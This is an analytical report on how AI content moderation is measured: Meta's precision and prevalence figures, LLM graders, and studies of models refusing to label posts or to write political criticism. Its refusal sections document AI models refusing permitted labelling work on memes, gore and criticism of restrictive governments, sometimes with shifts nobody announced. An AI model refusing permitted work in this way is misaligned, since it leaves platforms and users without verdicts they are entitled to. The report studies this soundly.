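Meta first published its global precision, the share of its removals that were correct, in December 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision was more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Of the hundreds of billions of items users produced that quarter, Meta removed less than 1 percent in total and less than 0.1 percent in error.

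Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, which together come to more than 570,000 a day. The 0.1 percent figure looks small because its denominator includes posts that no system would have questioned, such as birthday photographs. If people uploaded twice as many of these harmless posts, the figure would fall by about half even if Meta made the same number of mistakes.

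The precision figures are averages across very different rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) gives hundreds of millions of actions against spam on Facebook each quarter, and fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If Meta removed 300 million items for spam with 92 percent precision and 8 million for violence with 60 percent, overall precision would still be 91 percent. To account for this, Meta measures precision separately for each type of harm before adding up the wrongful removals. But the *Community Standards Enforcement Report Cross-Policy Data* presents both measures as totals, which cannot show how often the company is wrong about posts like the campaigner's.

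Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the measure covers "the majority of enforcement actions", so some actions are outside it. Its samples include several languages, but a global average doesn't show the precision in any one of them.

Precision also leaves out misses. If the invented platform removed only the most blatant posts, 4,000 correctly and 200 wrongly, its precision would rise to 95 percent while its misses tripled to 6,000. The number of enforcement mistakes can also fall because a platform removes fewer posts. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent since January, when it set out to allow more speech. Better judgment and fewer removals may both have contributed to that fall.

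Meta reported that its rate of mistakes was steady in the last quarter of 2025, except when a bug raised false positives by over 100 percent "during a very brief period" (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). The company did not say how long the period was, which posts the bug affected or whether it restored them. If wrongful removals had otherwise continued at the previous quarter's rate, the bug added more than half a million each day. A few such days would barely change a quarterly average.

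Meta's later *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, when LLMs were taking over much of the human review. It gives average precision as around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, the best figures Meta has published since it began reporting precision. They are evidence against any claim that the rollout caused a general collapse in accuracy. Because they are global averages, they cannot show whether the systems fail on nuanced posts outside English, as the employees complained.

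### Meta's figures on misses

Prevalence is the closest figure Meta publishes to a count of misses. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) defines it as the estimated share of content views that went to violating content. The invented example counted every rule-breaking post, but Meta's figure excludes posts removed before anyone sees them. It therefore measures the exposure that enforcement failed to prevent. It does not give recall, because it leaves out how much the platform caught.

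Counting views makes sense for material that does more harm the more people see it, but it suits targeted threats less well. If the post about the councillors is a real threat and 40 people see it, it counts for far less than a graphic video with a million views, even if one of the 40 is the councillor whose address the woman has been posting.

The measure also excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. For very rare violations, Meta's samples contain too few examples for an estimate, so the company gives only an upper limit. A limit of 4 views in 10,000 would be true whether the real number were 0.3 or 3, so a tenfold increase could go unseen. Kieran Maynard's *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, a dataset that runs to 2025, has Facebook prevalence figures for five of about 16 policy areas.

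Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also includes a "proactive rate", the share of the violating content Meta acted on that the company found before users reported it. People can easily mistake this for recall. If software on the invented platform found all 8,000 of the correctly removed posts before any user complained, the proactive rate would be 100 percent, even with 2,000 misses still up.

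Prevalence also depends on what the platform's rules prohibit. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta has reported steady prevalence across most problem areas. The two findings could both be correct, because Meta dropped several restrictions on speech about immigration and gender in January 2025, and comments that the new rules permit no longer count as misses, even if an outside group considers them hateful.

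New labelling practices can change measured prevalence even when the rules stay the same. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta said it only "appeared to increase" because the company had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. The two ranges do not overlap, but Meta calculates them to cover uncertainty from sampling, and they can be far too narrow when the labels are in doubt.

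In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the accounting firm EY examined Meta's metrics for the end of 2021 and found that the company had stated them fairly under its own criteria. EY also warned that different acceptable techniques could produce materially different measurements.

### Models compared with human reviewers

Meta's main evidence for replacing reviewers is its claim that, on average, its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations. Harrison Dupré quotes these figures from a November 2026 statement, but The Decoder had reported the same figures in June. Either Meta's tests gave identical results five months apart, while the company was moving to a different model, or the November statement repeated an older result.

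Both numbers are relative, and Meta's statement does not include the human error rates they start from. If human reviewers had produced the results in the table above, the models would catch 8,800 violations instead of 8,000, and misses would fall from 2,000 to 1,200, a drop of 40 percent. If people had caught 5,000 of the 10,000, the models would catch 5,500, and misses would fall by 10 percent.

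The 13 percent drop could also include a serious failure for one group. On the invented platform, wrongful removals would fall from 990 to about 861. That total is possible even if wrongful removals doubled for the group that writes 5 percent of posts, from about 50 to 99, as long as they fell by 19 percent for everyone else. Meta could show whether this happened by publishing the comparison for each policy and language.

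Meta said in March that its systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. If both reviewed the same posts, people had been catching less than half of it. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. These results are good evidence that models can find violations that people miss, at least where the violation follows a pattern. In the same announcement, Meta credited AI with an 80 percent drop in user reports of celebrity impersonation, which is weaker evidence because a convincing fake may attract no reports. The later average gains of 13 and 10 percent are far smaller than the March results for particular policies, so Meta probably published results from its strongest areas first.

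### When one model grades another

In the same month, Meta said it was using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, and that its next reports would reflect this. It did not say which model would label the content, how many of the labels would come from that model, or whether people would check them.

Pinterest used LLMs to label its samples, which was about 15 times faster than human review and cost over 90 percent less. The company could then measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly, and expose fewer people to disturbing material. The LLM's accuracy, judged against answers set by Pinterest's policy experts, was within about 3 percent of human reviewers'.

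The grader may make the same mistakes as the model that enforces the rules. Suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 misses in the earlier example are insults in a coded slang that the enforcing model doesn't recognize. Human graders who know the slang find all 2,000 (ignoring sampling error). The company then switches to a grader built on the same model, which passes the 1,500 insults as harmless and reports 500 misses. Measured recall rises from 80 to 94 percent, though nothing on the platform has changed. A larger sample would not help, because the grader would make the same mistake on every coded insult.

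Wrongful removals can go uncounted in the same way. If the grader repeats the misreading that caused 600 of the 990, it marks those 600 as correct, and measured precision rises from 89 to almost 96 percent.

Meta reported that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from between 0.10 and 0.11 percent in late 2025 to between 0.07 and 0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and credited LLMs with closing gaps in enforcement. That may well be true, since nudity is usually easier to recognise than coded speech. But a change in measurement could also have contributed to the fall. This was the first report since Meta had announced AI-assisted measurement, and Meta does not say in its overview whether AI labelled the samples. The relabelling on Instagram had already moved a similar figure by about as much. However, measured prevalence of violent and graphic content rose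 on both platforms, which Meta attributes to real-world events, so the labelling did not make every figure look better.

Graders can also exaggerate. Call the grader's recall r, and the share of innocent items it wrongly flags f. Then

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

Suppose 0.1 percent of a million views go to violating content, and the grader flags 90 percent of violating views (r) and 0.1 percent of the others (f). It then correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 violating views and wrongly flags 999 of the 999,000 others. The measured prevalence is 0.19 percent, nearly double the true 0.1 percent.

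If the company knows r and f, it can undo the error by rearranging the equation, a method known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

With the numbers above, this correction recovers the 0.1 percent. It can also fix the count in the coded-slang case. The grader recognised 500 of the 2,000 misses and flagged nothing innocent, so among the posts left up r is 25 percent and f is zero. Dividing 500 by 0.25 gives 2,000. But if the company had measured r on a convenient test set full of ordinary insults and got 90 percent, the corrected count would be about 560 and would still leave out most of the misses.

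The correction therefore depends on people labelling a sample of the posts given to the grader, including posts that both models passed. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers for this purpose and regularly retests the grader against expert answers. It also keeps the grader separate from the models that enforce its rules. It normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence or when the gap between the grader and people is large enough to look like a real trend.

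Coded insults with low risk scores are rare among the posts that people read, so a small validation sample may contain none. This makes misses hard to find and human checks expensive. The people checking also have to understand the slang. heise reports that Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If those reviewers missed the insults and also label the validation sample, their labels will match the model's and the misses won't be counted.

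Using a different company's model as the grader helps only if its errors are different from those of the model it grades. Dobi and colleagues compared several models from early 2026 with a single human reviewer in one policy area. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 points higher than the reviewer's, GPT-5.4's was 8 points lower and Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points lower. A company that switched its grader from Gemini to Claude could have measured fewer violations with no change in what users saw. A majority vote of three models did better than most of the individual models because it cancels errors that only one of them makes, but the vote will still be wrong if two of them misread the same slang.

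### When reviewers disagree

All of these measures depend on having a correct answer to compare decisions against, and a single trained reviewer doesn't always provide one. In Pinterest's comparison, precision and recall against the experts' answers were both about 3 points higher when three reviewers voted on each item than when one reviewer decided alone. It is therefore easier for a model to be "better than a human" if the human is one contractor than if it is a panel of three. Pinterest did not treat the experts' first answers as final either, and had them reconsider one of the two test sets before using it.

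Meta may have two people label an item in its samples, with a third to break a tie. This catches careless mistakes. It works less well on a post like the campaigner's, where reviewers may disagree because none of them knows that Thursday is polling day. More information would settle that case. In other cases, reviewers know all the facts and still disagree because the rule supports either verdict, as it did for many of the Bluesky posts on which two models disagreed. A vote then produces a label, but three other reviewers might choose the opposite one.

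Posts on which reviewers disagree limit how precisely anyone can measure accuracy. If every reviewer would approve 850 of 1,000 sampled removals and reject 50, but reviewers disagree on the other 100, measured precision can be anywhere from 85 to 95 percent, depending on how those 100 are labelled. Instagram's rise from just over 87 to about 92 percent would fit inside that range. A model trained on one team's decisions can also score well on the disputed posts by learning that team's habits, without being any more correct than a model that applies the rule the other way.

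Errors also differ in seriousness. When Pinterest's experts reviewed items that the grader had wrongly flagged, they found that most were borderline and few were plainly innocent. The company still counts these as errors, because the measure is supposed to follow the written policy, and uses them to tighten the prompt. For posts that attract many views day after day, the experts also decide whether the cause is an unclear policy, a new kind of threat or a real mistake by the model. An unclear policy needs rewriting, because extra labelling will not make the verdicts under it more accurate.

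A platform could publish how often its reviewers disagreed alongside its precision. A five-point gain in precision would be hard to explain by labelling alone if reviewers disagreed on 2 percent of sampled removals, but at 10 percent it could come entirely from a change in who broke the ties.

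## When the model declines to judge a post

Wrongful removals and misses can be counted only when the model gives a verdict, and sometimes it gives none. Suppose a councillor receives a death threat and posts a screenshot of it to show voters what the job involves. The platform sends her post to a model along with the rule on threats. Although the platform only wants a label, the model's safety training can make it apologise and decline to give one.

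Some models return an empty reply. The company that hosts the model may also run a separate filter on the model's inputs and outputs, and when the filter blocks a post, the platform receives an error. *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis* (2024) describes an early filter of this kind in Google's Gemini Pro. The filter's error message included a category and a severity, and customers could choose among four levels of filtering, including none. A platform may be able to loosen such a filter, but it can't switch off refusals the model learned in training.

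Some refusals are hard to recognise because they arrive as error messages, which a platform's software could easily record as technical faults. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, DeepSeek's service returned an invalid-request error with the message "Content Exists Risk", although the requests were correctly formatted. GPT-5 sometimes returned an error code that OpenAI's documentation did not list.

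### What happens to the post next

When a model declines to judge a post, the platform's software needs a default for handling it. Suppose a platform sends 10,000 reported posts to a model, which declines to judge 200 of them. Half of those 200 break the rules.

| Default after a refusal | Misses | Wrongful removals | Posts a person must review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the post up | 100 | 0 | 0 |
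| Remove the post | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Try a second model, then a person | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Send the post to a person | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The third row assumes that the second model answers 160 of the 200 and gets 90 percent of those right. The last two rows also assume that the reviewers make no mistakes.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 posts concern one ethnic group, and that the model refuses to judge 150 of them, out of 200 refusals in total, because they are full of slurs, some aimed at the group and some quoted by its members. The refusal rate is 15 percent on this subject and about 0.6 percent on everything else. If half of the 150 break the rules, leaving them all up keeps 75 attacks on the group online, while removing them all takes down 75 innocent posts, many by people describing the abuse they get. Under either default, a tenth of the posts accounts for three-quarters of the errors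 that refusals cause, which the overall refusal rate of 2 percent doesn't show.

One argument for removing posts the model refuses to judge is that the refusal is itself evidence about the post. *Optimus* (2025) describes toxicity classifiers that use the refusals of Meta's Llama 2 Chat models as their signal. But a refusal is better evidence that a post contains ugly words than that it breaks a rule, and the councillor's screenshot contains the threat word for word. If refused posts are left up instead, anyone who learns what triggers a refusal can add it to a post to avoid a verdict.

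Retrying the same prompt helps only with material that the model doesn't always refuse. *Longitudinal Monitoring* asked GPT-4.1 to repeat certain Wikipedia pages, making 100 requests for each page. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times. If a model refuses a post 75 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent, three retries have a 58 percent chance of producing an answer. If it refuses a post every time, retries only add cost.

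Referring the post to a person is the safest default, but it sends reviewers a concentrated supply of the material that automation was supposed to spare them. It also depends on having reviewers, and a platform that has cut its teams will be tempted to choose one of the options in the first two rows of the table.

### How often models refuse to label

Measured refusal rates in labelling tasks range from about 1 percent to 100 percent. At the low end, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label thousands of TikTok videos under 13 categories of harm, and Google's safety filters blocked 1.1 percent. In *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of whether models can recognise mental health crises, Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter blocked 14 of 600 items, or 2.3 percent, while most of the other commercial models labelled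 all 600.

GPT-4o mini, from 2024, did far worse on memes. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked it to classify 500 memes from a well-known hate speech benchmark. It refused 144 of the 487 that yielded usable results, or 30 percent. When they sent it the images from those 144 memes without the text, it refused 72, including a popular picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. They attributed the refusals of the other 72 memes to the text but did not test the text alone, so the combination of words and picture may have caused some of them.

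The highest refusal rate comes from a study of chatbots, *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which of two chatbot replies was more heavily moderated, but Google's service blocked every attempt, citing safety, so they used other models instead. The same model labelled nearly 99 percent of the TikTok videos it received, so a model's name is a poor guide to how often it will refuse. The rate also depends on the task, the material, the prompt and perhaps the filter settings.

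Models also differ in which subjects they decline to judge. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), models had to predict the emotions that pictures would arouse in viewers. GPT-4.1 blocked only sexually explicit images, while Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked gore, including accident victims, corpses and predators eating their prey. A platform that switched from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 2.5 Flash could stop getting verdicts on gory images even if its rules stayed the same.

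*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often nine models refused to rewrite hateful posts as inoffensive ones, which is a different task from labelling them. Mixtral, one of the nine, refused 3.7 percent of the posts in one collection and 32.5 percent in another. The second collection names ethnic and social groups much more often, which the researchers think probably explains the higher rate. If labelling follows the same pattern, refusals would be concentrated among posts about identity, as in the worked example.

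Putting the platform's policy in the prompt should reduce refusals, because it makes clear that the post is something to assess and not a request to fulfil, but there is little evidence that it does. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, told models to act as an expert safety classifier and gave them definitions of hate speech and its categories, and GPT-5 still refused some items. A different set-up of the task cut refusals to 77 of the 1,178 test items, or 6.5 percent. So the framing of the task can reduce refusals, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the policy. That would require running one model on the same posts with and without the policy, which none of these studies did.

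### Refusals that vanish from the scores

Many benchmarks exclude refused items when calculating a model's accuracy. Suppose a test contains 200 posts that break the rules, and a model refuses to judge 40 of them and catches 144 of the other 160. Its published recall would be 90 percent, but its recall on a platform that leaves refused posts up would be 72 percent.

Sun and colleagues excluded refusals from their scores, and Saffari and Pierri dropped refused videos from their estimates of harm. Only 1.1 percent of those videos were refused, so counting them all as harmful would have raised the overall harm rate by about one percentage point at most. The omission matters more for the most explicit material, which Saffari and Pierri acknowledge their method under-counts. *Visual Affect Analysis* reports results for every model on a reduced set without the blocked images. This makes the comparison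 between models fair, but it hides the advantage of a model that can handle the whole set.

*CRADLE Bench* handles this better by reporting two scores for Gemini. The main score leaves out the 14 items that the filter blocked, and the second counts them as errors, so readers can see how much the filter affects the result.

Selvanayagam and Kurti counted each refusal as a verdict of "hateful", which amounts to removal by default. Their results table is labelled as excluding refusals, but its cells add up to 487, so it appears to include them. In that case, 144 of the 217 memes listed as flagged never received a verdict from the model, and at least 31 of those 144 were harmless, because only 113 of the flags were correct.

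### The Oversight Board's test of political criticism

Researchers have most closely studied refusals in chat, where a model declines to write something, particularly refusals on political topics. In July 2026 Meta's Oversight Board published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

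Each model received seven requests. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. Two asked for an argument that violence against the target was justified and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. Each request named one of a place's four targets: a high office, a particular person, a governing institution or the government in general.

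The ten models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. The Board ran every request five times in March 2026, in English, from an Australian internet address, and collected 13,524 responses. It switched off the cloud providers' optional safety filters, so those filters cannot have caused the refusals. It counted a flyer that was neutral or praised its target as a refusal. It sorted the responses with CoPE, the small model trained to follow different policies, whose labels matched those of human reviewers on 97 percent of a test sample.

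On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14 percent about the permissive ones. Refusal rates varied widely between models, as these eight show.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
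| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. In one refusal it said it could not produce one about "any other political leader" either, but it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which does not apply to a user in Australia. The Board warns that such explanations do not reliably show why a model refused.

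Taiwan is an exception. It has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. Refusals may therefore depend on something that correlates with legal restrictions, such as how sensitive a place seems in the training data. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27. The association is clear, but its size is very uncertain because the sample had only ten hand-picked places.

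The legal setting made no significant difference to the other refusals. Models declined 41 percent of the opinion questions for both permissive and restrictive governments, and 92 to 94 percent of the requests involving violence. When they gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments and less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Of the responses that found no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, 57 percent mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive governments. Some of the apparent deference may therefore reflect the risk to users. The Board could not tell whether the refusals came from training data, alignment or deliberate restrictions.

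### Changes over time, place and interface

The results of a single test can also go out of date within weeks. *Longitudinal Monitoring* tested models every two weeks by asking them to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's image abroad rose from 20 to 60 percent. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, and OpenAI announced neither change.

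These jumps involve few pages. The rise on abortion came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Chance also matters. GPT-4.1 never refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular runs, but later refused it 75 times out of 100. The stated reasons explain little, since about 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, but the model repeated many pages longer than some it had rejected as too long.

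The language of a request and the country it comes from can also affect whether a model answers directly. For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models. They used sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages, sent through connections from 12 countries. In German, 14.3 percent of replies were evasive or heavily qualified, compared with 24.9 percent in Zulu. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated its replies to German political statements 74 percent more often for requests from India than for requests from Brazil. The researchers did not repeat each query, so some of the variation may be random.

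Their broad definition of moderation suits chat better than labelling. They count a reply as moderated if the model strongly disagrees with a statement that gay people are a burden on society, but a moderation system needs the model to make that judgment and give it as a label. Their figures for outright refusals are closer to what a platform would face. For hate speech, the rate of outright refusal was 8.5 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for the softer forms of moderation. Sexual content drew the most outright refusals, at 21.8 percent.

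Platforms usually reach an outside model through a programming interface (API), while the public uses a website. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt and colleagues sent the same 100 sensitive statements to both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT. With GPT-4o as the judge, both websites moderated 18 percent of replies, compared with 9 percent for Gemini's API and 13 percent for ChatGPT's. A separate classifier put the figures at 82 percent for the websites and 58 percent for the APIs. Both measures found more moderation on the websites, but their rates differed widely. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) also found that Gemini refused questions about political figures more often on its website than through its API. An auditor who tests the public chatbot may therefore overestimate how often the same company's model refuses inside a platform.

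### From chat answers to verdicts on posts

The studies of political speech, time, place and interface all tested chat answers rather than judgements of posts, so their refusal rates cannot be applied directly to moderation. Writing a flyer against the King of Thailand is a different task from deciding whether somebody else's flyer breaks a rule. Models refused more than 90 percent of the Board's requests for violent material. If they refused to label threats as often, no platform could use them for that work, but most of the refusal rates measured in labelling tasks are far lower.

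The studies show that refusals can depend on the country, the subject, the language and the date, and that a provider can change them without notice. That is a good reason to test for the same patterns in moderation, but it isn't evidence that they exist there. If they do, their effect depends on what the platform does by default with posts the model refuses to judge. A refusal to judge criticism of the Thai king does the critic no harm if the platform leaves such posts up, but if the platform removes them, the refusal has the same effect as enforcing Thai law worldwide.

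### What a platform would have to log

An auditor could settle much of this from the platform's records if the platform keeps the right ones. For every post it sends to a model, the platform would need to store the exact output or error code, the model and prompt versions, the filter settings, and when and from which region it sent the request. It would also need to record the post's language and subject, each retry and its result, the default the software applied, and what finally happened to the post.

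A yes-or-no field for refusals is not enough, because software often misidentifies them. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a small model labelled 218,901 replies as refusals, and a later check found that 36.5 percent of them probably were not. People also have trouble identifying partial refusals. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97 percent of full refusals but only 49 percent of partial ones. *Longitudinal Monitoring* also describes replies that appear to comply but leave out or replace part of the text. A platform that keeps the raw output can reclassify it when a better method becomes available.

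The platform should log the share of posts that the model refuses to judge, separately for each subject and language. People would then need to label a random sample of the refused posts to find out how many misses or wrongful removals the default produced. For each post it removes, the platform should also record whether a model or person reached a verdict first. Otherwise the councillor could receive a notice that her screenshot broke the rule on threats when no model or person had judged it against that rule.

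## How training choices in the model reach enforcement

A refusal is the easiest effect of training to notice, because the platform gets no verdict. Training also shapes the verdicts the model does give. Before a model reads the councillors post, its developer has chosen the text it learned from, listed harms, hired people to label examples and rewarded the model for some answers over others. The developer or the platform has then written system instructions, which the model receives with every post, and someone has set the score that triggers action.

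To find out how one of these choices affects enforcement, a researcher has to change only that choice. Outsiders can rarely do this with a large commercial model, so many studies compare finished models that differ in several ways. Such a comparison can show that two models handle a post differently, but not which choice caused the difference.

### Training text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested how training text affects a model's political leanings. The researchers took four copies of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far smaller than today's LLMs, and trained each further on a different source: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, posts from left-leaning Reddit forums, or posts from right-leaning forums. They first used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text from these sources. The extra training changed how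 the copies answered a political questionnaire. On a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), the left-leaning Reddit posts moved the model from 2.97 to −3.03.

The researchers then trained every copy on the same labelled hate speech, with the same settings. Overall balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless posts equal weight, barely differed among the four copies, ranging from 88.3 to 88.8 percent. The scores differed more when the researchers separated the posts by target. On hate against Black people, the copy trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 percent and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts 88.0. On hate against white people, the right-leaning Reddit copy scored highest, at 86.9 percent, and the left-leaning Reddit copy lowest, at 85.1. In a parallel test on misinformation, both left-leaning and right-leaning copies were stricter with outlets of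 the opposite leaning.

This is causal evidence, since only the political text differed, but most of the effects are a point or two, and they don't all divide by left and right. On hate against men, for example, the right-leaning Reddit copy scored lowest of the four, at 83.7 percent, and the right-leaning news copy scored highest, at 86.9. It is also unclear how large the effect would be in a current LLM, which learns from far more text and then goes through several more stages of training.

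Some training text now comes from other models. For *PersonaHate* (2026), eight LLMs wrote hate speech about 34 identity groups to train and test detectors. The paper reports that using several models made the text more varied and less dependent on any one model's safety behaviour. A detector trained on text from only one model would presumably get few examples of whatever that model declines to write.

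### The list of harms

The definition of harm a model is given can change which kind of mistake it makes. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave models several definitions and compared their errors. Under one definition, every model made far more wrongful flags than misses, apparently because it reacted to surface cues such as ugly words. Under definitions based on intent or actionable content, most errors on a collection of public comments were misses, but most models still caught a relatively high share of the unsafe text in a collection of conversations with chatbots.

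That experiment changed the definition in the prompt. The nearest evidence on a list that a developer trains into the model is that Llama Guard 4's wrongful flags dropped when researchers gave it Bluesky's policy instead of its own list.

### The people who label examples

Suppose a developer collects training labels by having three people vote on each example, and one example resembles the councillors post. If a share q of the available labellers would call it a threat, the chance that at least two of the three do so is

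3q²(1 − q) + q³

In a pool where 30 percent of people would see a threat, the post gets that label about 22 percent of the time. In a pool where 60 percent would, it gets the label about 65 percent of the time. A 30-point difference between the pools becomes a 43-point difference in the training data. The instructions can have the same effect as recruitment. If they tell labellers to mark any unclear threat as a threat, the share who would label the post a threat rises in both pools.

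There is little evidence tracing labellers' influence all the way to a model's moderation verdicts. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, cite research in which annotators' beliefs and identities shaped the labels they chose. Chat models also tend to give left-libertarian answers to political questionnaires, and Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, report that the dominant explanation is the make-up of the people who rated answers during training. That explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation. Testing it would require training two copies of the same model, each on labels from a different group of people, and comparing their verdicts.

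### Preference training

Late in training, developers reward a model for answers that people (or other models) prefer. The model learns much of what it knows about harmful requests at this stage, including when to refuse them. A model without this training might seem a more neutral judge of ugly posts, and some people promote "uncensored" models, which have minimal safety training, for roughly that reason.

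Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared how well safety-trained and uncensored models detect hate speech. Under strict scoring, the safety-trained models were right 69.0 percent of the time and the uncensored ones 64.1 percent. Both kinds failed on irony and were overconfident. The researchers caution against attributing the gap to safety training alone, because they compared models as released, which can differ in other ways.

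The Bluesky results seem to show the opposite. Llama Guard 4, which had extra safety training, caught fewer violations than the general-purpose model it is built on. The two findings may differ because broad safety training teaches a model to recognize hatred, whereas a guard model's training ties it to one developer's list. Nobody has tested this with versions of a single model.

Models also err in opposite directions. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, flagged 85 percent of harmless content and missed 8 percent of harmful content. OLMo, another open model, had a low false alarm rate but the highest miss rate in the test. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) had reported the same oversensitivity as Llama 3.1 8B's in a Llama 2 chat model and in Mixtral. Safety training is one possible explanation for this oversensitivity.

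But Civelli and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 10,000 posts from a collection in which most are harmless, and it labelled 77 percent of them correctly. A model that flagged 85 percent of harmless posts couldn't have done that. How often a model flags harmless posts evidently depends heavily on the prompt and the material, so a rate measured in one test does not carry over to another.

### System instructions

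Researchers have mostly tested system instructions by assigning personas, short descriptions of a person whose point of view the model must adopt. The model and the posts stay the same, so any systematic change in the verdicts comes from the instructions.

Civelli and colleagues had six open models from Meta, Alibaba and others answer a 62-item political questionnaire under 200,000 personas, then kept the 400 most extreme personas for each model. Adopting these personas hardly changed the models' overall accuracy in judging posts. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, got 80.8 percent of text posts right with no persona and 81.3 percent on average with one. The share of posts they flagged changed more: Llama 3.1 70B flagged 31.5 percent with right-wing authoritarian personas and 36.7 percent with left-wing libertarian ones.

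The effects were largest on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. Human annotators had labelled all of them hateful, so a lower figure in this table means more misses.

| Group attacked | Caught by Llama 3.1 70B with left-wing personas | With right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |
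| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% |

With either kind of persona, the model more readily flagged content targeting that persona's own side. Qwen2.5-32B behaved similarly. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B flagged more content with left-wing personas, regardless of the target. Averaging over all the targets would hide most of the partisan pattern.

A platform is unlikely to give its moderation model a Marxist persona, so these results show how much instructions can change a model's judgments rather than how much they usually do. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families with hundreds of combinations of wording, answer format and persona. Personas changed the models' hate scores by a statistically clear but modest amount, and the wording of the instructions mattered about as much.

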